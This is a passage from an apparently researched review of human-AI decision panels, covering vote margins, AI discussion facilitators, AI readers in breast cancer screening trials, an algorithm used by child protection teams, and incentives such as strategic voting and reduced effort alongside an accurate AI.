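Sasahara and colleagues argue that even ideal panels will often look divided, and they use a mathematical model to show how often. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time (counting a tie as half right). Yet by their formula, at least two advisers will be on each side in about 95% of cases. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will still be on each side in 61% of cases.

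The margin matters, though. After an 8–6 vote, the majority of those 14 advisers is right only 84.5% of the time, the same as after a 2–0 vote. Six votes on each side cancel out, leaving two votes with odds of 7 to 3 each, or about 5.4 to 1 when multiplied together.

The same calculation shows how reliable each verdict of the worked panel is, with sealed votes and the AI breaking ties.

| How the votes fall | Share of cases | Decision right |
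|---|---|---|
| All four members agree | 38.1% | 99.6% |
| The AI and two humans against one human | 39.4% | 96.4% |
| The AI and one human against two humans | 16.9% | 75% |
| Three humans against the AI | 5.6% | 75% |

The panel's overall accuracy of 92.8% understates its accuracy in the first two rows and greatly overstates it in the last two. A panel should therefore disclose how its members voted and how often it has been right after similar votes. It should also say whether members knew one another's verdicts when they voted, because a 4–0 vote is much weaker evidence if three members had already seen the fourth's answer.

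Sasahara and colleagues add that when the panel gives a single answer, people should still see a minority member's warning about a potentially serious risk. If three engineers approve a building and the AI rejects it because of a cracked beam, the owner should hear about the beam.

### AI facilitators and devil's advocates

Sealed votes protect independence, but they prevent members from sharing what they know. If one member of a hiring committee has spoken to a candidate's former employer, the others can learn what the employer said only through discussion. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member has only some of the facts and the group must pool them to find the best option. Two recent experiments tested whether an AI that had neither the facts nor the correct answer could help by running the discussion.

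In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), groups chose a city for a sporting event. The AI got them to share more facts but had no significant effect on the decision. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups chose a candidate for an academic job. With an AI facilitator, the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

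| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
| AI | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When it spoke | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When a separate check rated a message as useful |
| What it did | Prompted quiet members, tallied pros and cons | Prompted quiet members, summarised, played devil's advocate |
| Where members' own facts pointed | All to the same wrong city | Each to a different candidate |
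| Pay | Flat fee | Fee plus a bonus if all members chose correctly |
| Counted as correct | Most members reported the best city as the group's choice | All three members chose the best candidate |
| Correct without AI | 31% | 32.6% |
| Correct with AI | 23% | 56.5% |

The most important difference between the two experiments may be the members' starting positions. Alsobay and colleagues gave every member facts that favoured the same wrong city, so each group began close to a consensus. In the other experiment, each member's facts pointed to a different one of three candidates, so one member of every group began with reason to argue for the right candidate, and the group had to recognise that the argument was good.

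In the city task, all five members contributed a new fact in 61% of groups with the AI's help, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. Adding up the pros and cons that the AI-assisted groups mentioned would have led 63% of them to the best city, but only 23% chose it, so a lack of facts wasn't the main obstacle. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members' first impressions affected how they used new facts. A devil's advocate might have helped these groups, but their facilitator didn't act as one.

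Córdova and colleagues' measure of success may also have enlarged the effect they found. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and AI facilitation made unanimous votes much more likely. It may have turned some 2–1 votes for the best candidate into unanimous ones without changing the majority's choice. The experiments differ in too many other ways, including the AI model and the pay, to show which difference mattered most.

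Córdova and colleagues also compared an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group with one that messaged each member privately. Both led to the right choice in 26 of 46 groups, but participants preferred the shared facilitator. It also seems better for a panel that has to explain its decisions, because every member can see what the AI said to the others.

Chun-Wei Chiang, one of the researchers on the hiring experiment, had already studied groups that receive an AI's recommendation. In 2023 Chiang and co-authors compared how groups and individuals used an AI when predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. In 2024 they added a language model to such groups as a devil's advocate. They found some evidence that the model helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately when it argued against the AI's recommendation. On a mixed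 panel, a devil's advocate may therefore be most useful when the humans have quickly agreed with the AI.

Participants in both facilitation experiments were strangers who met once in a text chat. Permanent panels, such as child protection teams, have working relationships and hierarchies that an AI facilitator might handle less well.

### A sequence for the panel

A panel that judges many cases could combine sealed votes with discussion in five steps.

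1. **Every member judges the case alone.** The humans record their verdicts and any doubts, and the AI judges the case without seeing them. This step has the strongest support, from the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, although those tested one or two humans per case and not a full panel.
2. **The chair reveals all the votes at once and applies the decision rule.** If the panel is usually right after such a vote, the decision stands. On the worked panel, this would settle 775 of every 1,000 cases, with about 16 mistakes. The support for this step comes from the theory of cascades and the arithmetic above.
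3. **The panel discusses the close cases.** On the worked panel, the other 225 cases contain 56 of its 72 mistakes, so discussion has the most to offer there. A shared AI facilitator can summarise, prompt quiet members and challenge quick agreement. The evidence for using one is mixed, and it is weakest when everyone starts out with the same wrong opinion.
4. **Members vote again in secret, and the panel keeps both sets of votes.** Secrecy prevents a cascade in the second round, but neither facilitation experiment compared secret and open voting. The panel can test the value of its discussions by comparing both rounds with later outcomes. On the worked panel, the first votes are right in 75% of close cases, so discussion is worth the time only if the second votes do better.
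5. **The panel publishes the decision with the final split, its past accuracy after similar votes and any serious minority warning.** Sasahara and colleagues derive the case for showing the split from their model, and they leave it to future experiments to find out which way of presenting it helps people most.

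## How mixed panels have performed in breast screening and child protection

Breast screening programmes used small panels of experts long before AI. In much of Europe, two people read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a further review settles doubtful cases. Researchers can therefore add an AI to a panel whose rules and error rates they already know, then wait a few years to learn which women had cancer. Child protection teams also decide together, but no later test shows whether each decision was right.

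### Double reading as a vote

Each reader votes to clear a woman until her next screening or to recall her for more tests. If clearing counts as approval, missing a cancer is a false approval and recalling a healthy woman is a false rejection.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, describe the rule in Norway:

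1. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious).
2. If both give only scores of 1, the woman is clear.
3. If either gives a score of 2 or more, the two discuss the case and decide whether to recall her.
4. If they can't agree, they consult a third radiologist.

The first stage is a hierarchy because both readers must clear the woman. The second stage reduces the false rejections that this rule produces. Programmes call the second stage arbitration or a consensus meeting, and some, like Norway's, also use it for cases that both readers flagged.

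| First votes | Women | Recalls after discussion | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 437,096 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One flags | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 1.9 |
| Both flag | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 | 16.4 |

Of the cancers that screening found, 23% were flagged by only one of the two readers. A single reader would have missed half of those on average, or about one in nine of all the cancers found.

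Discussion also misses some cancers, even when every panel member is human. Within two years of being cleared after discussion, 117 women developed an interval cancer, a cancer found between screenings. Their rate was 3.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both readers had cleared at once, so a reader's suspicion still indicated a higher risk after the panel had dismissed it. Radiologists in a Swiss programme had noticed and discussed an abnormality in 26.1% of the women who later had interval cancers, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. They investigated about half of these women further without finding cancer and dismissed the abnormality in the rest.

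### AI as triage and support

The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening was MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set out the procedure. A commercial AI called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many humans would read it:

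- a score of 1 to 9 sent the mammogram to one radiologist;
- a score of 10 sent it to two;
- scores in roughly the top 1% also carried a flag, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists knew the risk score from the start. They first read each mammogram without the AI's marks on suspicious areas, then switched on any marks. They could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. In both groups, when two people read a mammogram, the second could see the first one's assessment.

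The AI could not clear or recall anyone, but its score alone determined whether a second person read a mammogram, and it influenced what the readers looked for. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a disagreement brings in the second reader instead. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the researchers wanted the score to sway the radiologists, who should be less likely to miss a cancer if they knew a mammogram was high-risk and less likely to raise a false alarm if they knew it was low-risk.

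Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines that result with the earlier findings. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
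|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI support cut the number of human readings per woman by 44%, from 2.07 to 1.15, including those at consensus meetings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less work. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases", but the trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be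 due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity is better established, but it came mainly from screening finding 76 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. If most of the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. That last concern is eased somewhat because 53 of the 76 were invasive and AI support found no more of the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Longer follow-up is needed to show how many of these women benefited from an early diagnosis.

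The radiologists often overruled the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with the extra flag, although they had been instructed to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls to the group's total of 1,110.

MASAI compared two whole procedures, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the routing, the scores or the marks. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö did all the readings, using one AI and one make of X-ray machine. Figures from routine use elsewhere also show a gain, though without random assignment. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, AI-supported screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, and recalled slightly fewer women, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

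### AI as second reader

An AI can also replace one of the two readers. It then has a real vote, because if it and the human reader both clear a woman, nobody else looks at her mammogram.

Early estimates of how mixed panels would perform in breast screening came from simulations. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) substituted an AI for the second reader on 275,900 past mammograms. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, they used the original human decision. If both original readers had cleared a woman, the simulation cleared her too, whatever the AI recommended. The simulation estimated a 30% to 45% saving in human work, but it could not show whether the AI would help people find cancers they had missed.

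*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 50,000 women from two centres in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers excluded mammograms that the AI couldn't process and a few with poor records, which left 45,602. One arm combined the verdicts of the two original human readers, and the other combined the first reader's verdict with that of an AI made by Google. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every recall. For the study, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated afresh the 8,732 cases from both arms that needed it. They could see the AI's marks, and their decisions had no effect on the women's care.

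The study counted every cancer found within 39 months of the original screening. The table shows how many of these cancers at least one reader had flagged, and how many the panel still recalled after arbitration.

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
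| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

With the AI as second reader, the panel flagged 124 of the later cancers, compared with 51 for two humans. After arbitration, 31 and 21 remained flagged. The AI could have helped find many cancers earlier, but the arbitrators rejected most of those flags. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. On both measures, the panel with the AI met the researchers' standard for being no worse than two humans.

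The arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical of the AI. It wrongly recommended recall for 3,124 healthy women whose cases reached arbitration, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it in 2,307 of those cases (74%). They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer: 13 whose cancers the original screening had found, 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancers were found at the next screening.

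Of these 2,400 overrides, 96% were right, which easily passes the test that overrides should be right more often than wrong. The test is easy to pass because so few women have cancer that almost any decision to clear somebody will be right. The arbitrators prevented about 25 false recalls for each cancer they dismissed, so their overrides did more good than harm unless missing a chance to catch a cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as a false recall.

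Recalling all 93 women might not have led doctors to all 93 cancers. Radiologists had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer in only 48 of those. If only those 48 count, the arbitrators prevented nearly 50 false recalls for each cancer they dismissed.

Earlier mammograms may explain some of the mistaken overrides. The arbitrators had earlier mammograms for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The AI did not analyse these earlier images. A reader who saw that a spot had not changed in three years could reasonably dismiss the AI's warning, and would usually be right. The AI also made more wrong marks on these women's mammograms, averaging 1.27 per woman, compared with 0.52 for women with cancer in general. Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI access to earlier images, showing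 its confidence in each mark and telling readers how its past warnings turned out.

Using the AI halved the number of initial human readings, but the number of arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by 36% and 44% respectively. These figures leave out the 8.7% of women whose mammograms the AI couldn't process, which two humans would still have to read.

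A live Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, also supports replacing one of the two radiologists with an AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. The AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance.

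### AI as third reader

A programme with enough radiologists can keep both human readers and add an AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this in live screening of 15,356 women in Germany, using nearly the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The case went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist suspected cancer or the AI gave it the top risk score of 10. There, the two readers and a programme director could see the AI's result and decided whether to recall the woman.

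The AI could put a case on the agenda, but it couldn't take one off or recall anyone. This is close to the sequence recommended earlier, in which members first vote separately and then discuss the doubtful cases.

| Readers | Cases at consensus meetings | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| Two humans and the AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |
| One human and the AI (estimate) | 1,848 | 704 | 110 |

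Adding the AI led to ten more cancer diagnoses, 861 more discussions and 149 more recalls. That is about 86 discussions and 15 recalls for each extra cancer, whereas the two humans had recalled between six and seven women for each cancer they found. The last row of the table suggests that one human and the AI could have found five more cancers than two humans, with only 15 more recalls, although the difference in cancers found could be due to chance.

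The AI and the humans tended to miss different kinds of cancer, and those that only the AI found were generally less urgent than some of those it missed. Of the ten cancers that only the AI flagged, nine were invasive, and all nine were of a subtype with a relatively good prognosis. Humans found 13 cancers that the AI scored below 10, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

The study did not follow up the women whom the consensus meetings cleared. The meetings cleared about 712 of the extra cases that the AI had referred to them, and the NHS results suggest that some of those women may have had cancer.

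### Choosing among the three designs

The three studies measured different things, so their results can't be ranked by the number of cancers found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study and reports a 13% higher detection rate with AI, but advises against using that figure because the trials addressed different questions.

| | Triage and support (MASAI) | Second reader (Warren and colleagues) | Third reader (Lehnen and colleagues) |
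|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Randomised trial | Past mammograms, new arbitration | Live screening, no control group |
| Cancers found, without and with AI | 262 and 338 | 347 and 356 | 105 and 115 |
| Women recalled, without and with AI | 1.9% and 2.1% | 4.2% and 3.9% | 4.5% and 5.5% |
| Effect on human work | 44% fewer readings | About 40% less reading time | 861 more cases to discuss |
| Follow-up of cleared women | Two years | 39 months | None |

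For a programme that is short of radiologists, triage has the strongest evidence. In a randomised trial, it reduced their work without significantly increasing the number of false recalls. Using the AI as a third reader makes sense only if the programme has staff for the extra meetings and thinks finding more cancers is worth the extra recalls.

None of the three studies assigned women to an AI-only group, so they show only that a mixed panel can match or outperform a human one. This is a weaker finding than complementarity, which means that a mixed panel outperforms both humans alone and AI alone.

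### A child protection trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested an algorithm with child protection teams in a large Colorado county. These teams have no definitive test, like a biopsy in breast screening, to settle a case. Teams of about five social workers, led by a supervisor, meet on weekday mornings to review reports of suspected abuse or neglect. They hear each allegation, look up the family's history and decide whether to send an investigator. The decision must be unanimous, and the teams investigate about 30% of cases.

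The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Households were randomly assigned to two groups, and for about half of them the team could see an algorithm's score for each child. A family stayed in the same group if it was reported again.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The predicted chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The algorithm was a fairly simple statistical model that relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services and had no information about the new allegation. Someone on the team, usually the supervisor, looked up the score after the others had heard the allegation. Teams did not have to use the score, but their notes record one in at least 73% of cases where one was available.

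Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure outcomes. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer visits for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. A harm index combining six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The fall in the index is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and the fall in injuries is not quite significant (*p* = 0.068). Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them. When each relevant hospital visit is counted once, the fall is 13% (*p* = 0.10). However, all six measures moved in the same direction, and children whose teams tried to look up a score but found it temporarily unavailable did no better than the control group.

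The teams did not follow the score mechanically. They investigated no more children overall than before, and no more of those with high scores, but they chose different children at a given level of risk. When the teams could see scores, the children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group.

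Workers had good reasons to depart from the score. State law requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and therefore a low score. A child with a long history may score 20, but the team shouldn't investigate if the new report describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect.

The teams' notes suggest how a score could help them even though they didn't follow it. With scores available, the notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the team recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

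### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The law did not allow the researchers to let the algorithm decide, so they estimated what would have happened. They took the children in the control group and supposed that the algorithm would investigate the 30% with the highest scores. This left three kinds of case:

- If the human team had made the same choice, the child's actual outcome stood.
- If the humans had investigated and the algorithm would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the algorithm.
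- If the algorithm would have investigated and the humans had not, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

Even on these generous terms, the algorithm alone did slightly worse than teams with access to it, assuming an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. That assumption is plausible, since children who went into foster care differed from the rest by only about half a standard deviation. But the teams' advantage was not statistically significant, so the trial supports complementarity without proving it.

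A second calculation tested whether the teams should have followed the algorithm slightly more, for example by investigating every child with a score of 20. Among children with that score whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above when teams could see the scores. Teams that saw the scores had apparently found most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have caught, without investigating all the others.

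These estimates apply to an algorithm that was trained to predict foster care placements and had no information about the current allegation. An AI that could read the call notes might do better alone, and the humans would then have less to add.

### Black children and team size

The trial also offers some evidence that scores can reduce racial disparities. Teams that could not see the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores. Among teams that could see the scores, the two rates were similar. Grimon and Mills detected no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children, although they had too few cases to rule one out.

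The trial included only 170 Black children, fewer than 4% of the total, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all risk levels, the investigation rate for Black children fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, with wide uncertainty. The gap in harm between Black children and others also appeared to narrow, but the change was not statistically significant. If the algorithm had decided alone, it would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than human teams did, without a matching reduction in harm.

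The findings about team size are weaker still. Most teams had four to six members, and the algorithm seemed to help larger teams more, but the difference could be due to chance. Larger teams did show clearer gains in equity on some measures. The researchers did not assign team sizes at random, and no social worker decided alone, so the trial can't show whether an algorithm helps a group more than it helps an individual.

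### Why the results differ

Advice was less useful in a bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) found that the assessments did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions, and that the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than the judge. Grimon and Mills point out that research on this experiment concerns only one judge, so it provides little evidence about judges in general and none about panels.

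In each setting, the humans had information that the AI lacked. Radiologists could compare a mammogram with earlier ones, social workers knew the new allegation, and the judge could hear from both sides. The judge's accuracy did not improve, so extra information is evidently not enough. It may also matter whether people know what the AI has already taken into account. The social workers had trained with examples of when the score would be misleading, and they knew that it summarised the family's history, so they could treat it as one part of the evidence and supply the rest. The NHS arbitrators saw a mark on an image with no explanation, and had to guess whether the AI had detected something they had missed.

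People also need to find out when the AI was right. A radiologist who recalls a woman soon learns the result of her tests. In MASAI, AI support increased cancer detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to trust the AI as its warnings proved correct, though chance could also explain the rise. The judge and the social workers get much poorer feedback because they can't see what harm they prevented.

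In these studies, humans made the final decision on every case that the AI flagged, but not on every case that it rated low-risk. In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms with low AI scores, and an AI that replaces the second reader can help to clear a woman whom another human might have recalled. In the German study, two radiologists read every mammogram whether or not the AI flagged it, and they found all four of the triple-negative cancers that the AI had scored too low.

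## Incentives: strategic votes, effort and fear of blame

The figures for the worked panel assume that its three humans read every case carefully and vote as their own evidence suggests. Even members who all want the right answer can have good reasons to do otherwise.

### Voting against one's own evidence

Suppose the panel approves a case only if all four members vote to approve it. Good and bad cases are equally common, and approving a bad case does as much harm as rejecting a good one. One of the humans has read the file and doubts that the case is good. Any vote to reject is decisive, so her vote matters only if the other two humans and the AI all approve. If they are voting honestly, the odds that the case is good are then 3 × 3 × 9, or 81 to 1. Her own doubt divides those odds by 3, which leaves 27 to 1, so she should vote to approve.

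In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that honest voting by everyone may not be a Nash equilibrium, even when all the members want the same thing. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

The other two humans can reason in the same way. If all three always approve, the AI in effect decides alone. The vote of a human who doubts a case then matters whenever the AI approves it, but the odds that the case is good are still 9 ÷ 3, or 3 to 1, so no human has a reason to change.

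Strategic voting makes this panel more accurate. If every member voted honestly under unanimity, the panel would be right 68.9% of the time, because it would reject 62% of good cases. With strategic voting, the AI's vote alone decides the outcome, and the AI is right 90% of the time. But the false approval rate rises from 0.2% to 10%, and a panel that requires unanimity presumably does so to keep that rate low. The minutes would also record four approvals, although three of them carried no information.

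Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that strategic voting under a unanimity rule can lead juries to convict many innocent people and acquit many guilty ones, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. The same can happen on an all-human panel whose members are each right 75% of the time. If three members vote honestly under unanimity, they approve 1.6% of bad cases. In the equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy, a member who doubts a case approves it anyway 30% of the time, and the panel approves 10.8% of bad cases. With twelve members, doubters approve 82% of the time and the panel approves 17.3% of bad cases. In equilibrium, panels of both sizes reject more than 40% of good cases.

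Some people do vote strategically. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six faced a decision like a jury's. When the rule required unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence pointed to innocence. The model of strategic voting explained individual votes well, but the groups' decisions differed from its predictions.

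### Rules that make honest voting rational

The doubter on the worked panel would vote honestly if a false approval did more than 27 times as much harm as a false rejection. Above that same ratio, requiring all four approvals becomes the best rule, given the harm each error does. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, prove that honest voting is rational whenever a panel uses the best possible rule for its members' accuracies and the harm of errors. If it were not, a member could improve the results by voting against her evidence. A rule that made the same change to her vote automatically would then be better than the best rule, which is impossible.

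The guarantee is weaker when every vote must count equally. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the example of a committee with two members, an expert who is always right and a second member who is almost always right. One option is slightly more likely to be correct, so it wins ties. The second member should always vote for the other option. If the expert also votes for it, it wins 2–0. If not, the tie goes to the likelier option. The committee therefore always follows the expert's vote. A human on a panel with a much more accurate AI could face a similar choice.

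On the worked panel, an imperfect rule can still keep votes honest. Suppose a false approval is four times as harmful as a false rejection, and the panel requires three approvals out of four, the simple rule suggested earlier as an alternative to an AI veto. If a human member doubts a case, her vote changes the outcome only when exactly two of the others approve it. The odds that the case is good are then 1.4 to 1, below the 4 to 1 needed to approve it, so she should vote to reject, as her doubt suggests. Members have reason to vote against their own judgment mainly when a panel demands more agreement than the harm of its errors justifies.

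### A preliminary vote

A panel can also let members share their evidence before the binding vote. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the standard model of a jury. Coughlan finds general conditions under which honest voting is then an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

In the worked example, a non-binding first vote would let the doubter learn what the others think instead of having to guess. The table assumes that the odds are even, that errors are equally harmful and that the humans weigh the first votes correctly.

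| Procedure under unanimity | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, everyone honest | 0.2% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| One vote, humans always approve | 10% | 10% | 90.0% |
| Preliminary vote, then all four vote and the AI repeats its verdict | 5.8% | 11.4% | 91.4% |
| Preliminary vote, then only the humans vote | 7.2% | 7.2% | 92.8% |

The last procedure matches the best weighted majority and leaves the final decision to the humans. But it requires them to give the AI's first vote twice the weight of one of their own, and people often give AI advice too little weight.

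*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) studies a preliminary poll followed by a binding majority vote. Some voters want whichever option the facts favour, while others always want approval or always want rejection. The aim is to reach the decision most voters would choose if they knew the facts.

They prove that as the number of voters grows, the probability of reaching that decision approaches 100% in every equilibrium. They define equilibrium strictly, requiring that no group of voters could gain noticeably by acting together. In one such equilibrium, undecided voters report their own evidence in the first round, look at the count, and then vote for the option that now seems better. Two rounds also work whenever one round does, since voters can ignore the first-round poll.

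The poll helps most when evidence is biased. Suppose interviewers get a good impression of 80% of qualified candidates and 60% of unqualified ones. An honest majority would hire almost everyone. But if 40 people vote, of whom five always say yes and three always say no, a qualified candidate gets about 31 yes votes on average and an unqualified one about 24, so voters who see the count can tell the two apart.

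Han and colleagues tried this example with AI voters. The second round helps only voters who can work out what the first-round count means. When the voters knew the exact probabilities, DeepSeek R1 reached the right decision in 56% of one-round votes and 88% of two-round votes, while GPT-4o did so in 50% of one-round votes and 48% of two-round votes.

These theorems are about large groups, not panels of four, and they assume that neither fixed camp has a majority. On a small board, a director who wants a merger regardless of the evidence can support it in the poll to mislead the others, and there may be too few honest votes to outweigh hers.

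### Less effort beside an accurate AI

A human whose vote seldom matters also has less reason to read the file. On a panel of three humans and no AI, each human is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens in 37.5% of cases. If the AI joins the panel and breaks ties, a human is pivotal only when both other humans oppose the AI, which happens in 11.25% of cases. Reading carefully instead of guessing then adds only 2.8 correct decisions per 100 cases, compared with 9.4 without the AI.

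If all three humans respond by reading less carefully, the panel can become less accurate than the AI alone. A unanimous human vote to overrule the AI helps only if three humans who agree are more reliable than the AI, which is no longer true once each human's accuracy drops below about 67.5%. If each human were right 60% of the time, the panel would be right 86.4% of the time.

In an experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none, according to the business scholar Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

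Other evidence suggests that people can cut their effort a good deal without losing much accuracy. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, while showing them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it an even chance. In a second experiment, showing the AI's estimates reduced effort by roughly a tenth overall. The researchers estimated that the accuracy of people's own evidence, without the AI's, fell by 2.7 percentage points on statements that the AI rated as probably false, but hardly changed on average.

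The AI's estimates were therefore still worth showing. Dell'Acqua found a much larger loss of effort, which Agarwal and colleagues put at nearly 40%. When the loss is that large, giving people less precise advice can be better. A panel can check which situation it is in by slipping in cases with known answers and comparing its members' accuracy with and without the AI.

### What to show people and what to automate

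Agarwal and colleagues used their first experiment to predict how well different ways of dividing the work would do, then tested the predictions on new participants.

| Who decides | Right |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI, in every case | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

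In the last row, the AI decided alone when it estimated the chance that a statement was true at below 33% or above 69%. The gain came almost entirely from dividing the cases this way. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The AI was unsure about those cases, so its estimates gave people little information.

People have less to add when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues predict that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access would be right 86.4% of the time alone and 86.7% under the best division of labour, with people deciding 13.9% of cases. Accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people made every decision and could see the AI's estimates. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new AI's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

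Participants ignored good advice mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much, but professionals may make a different mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance.

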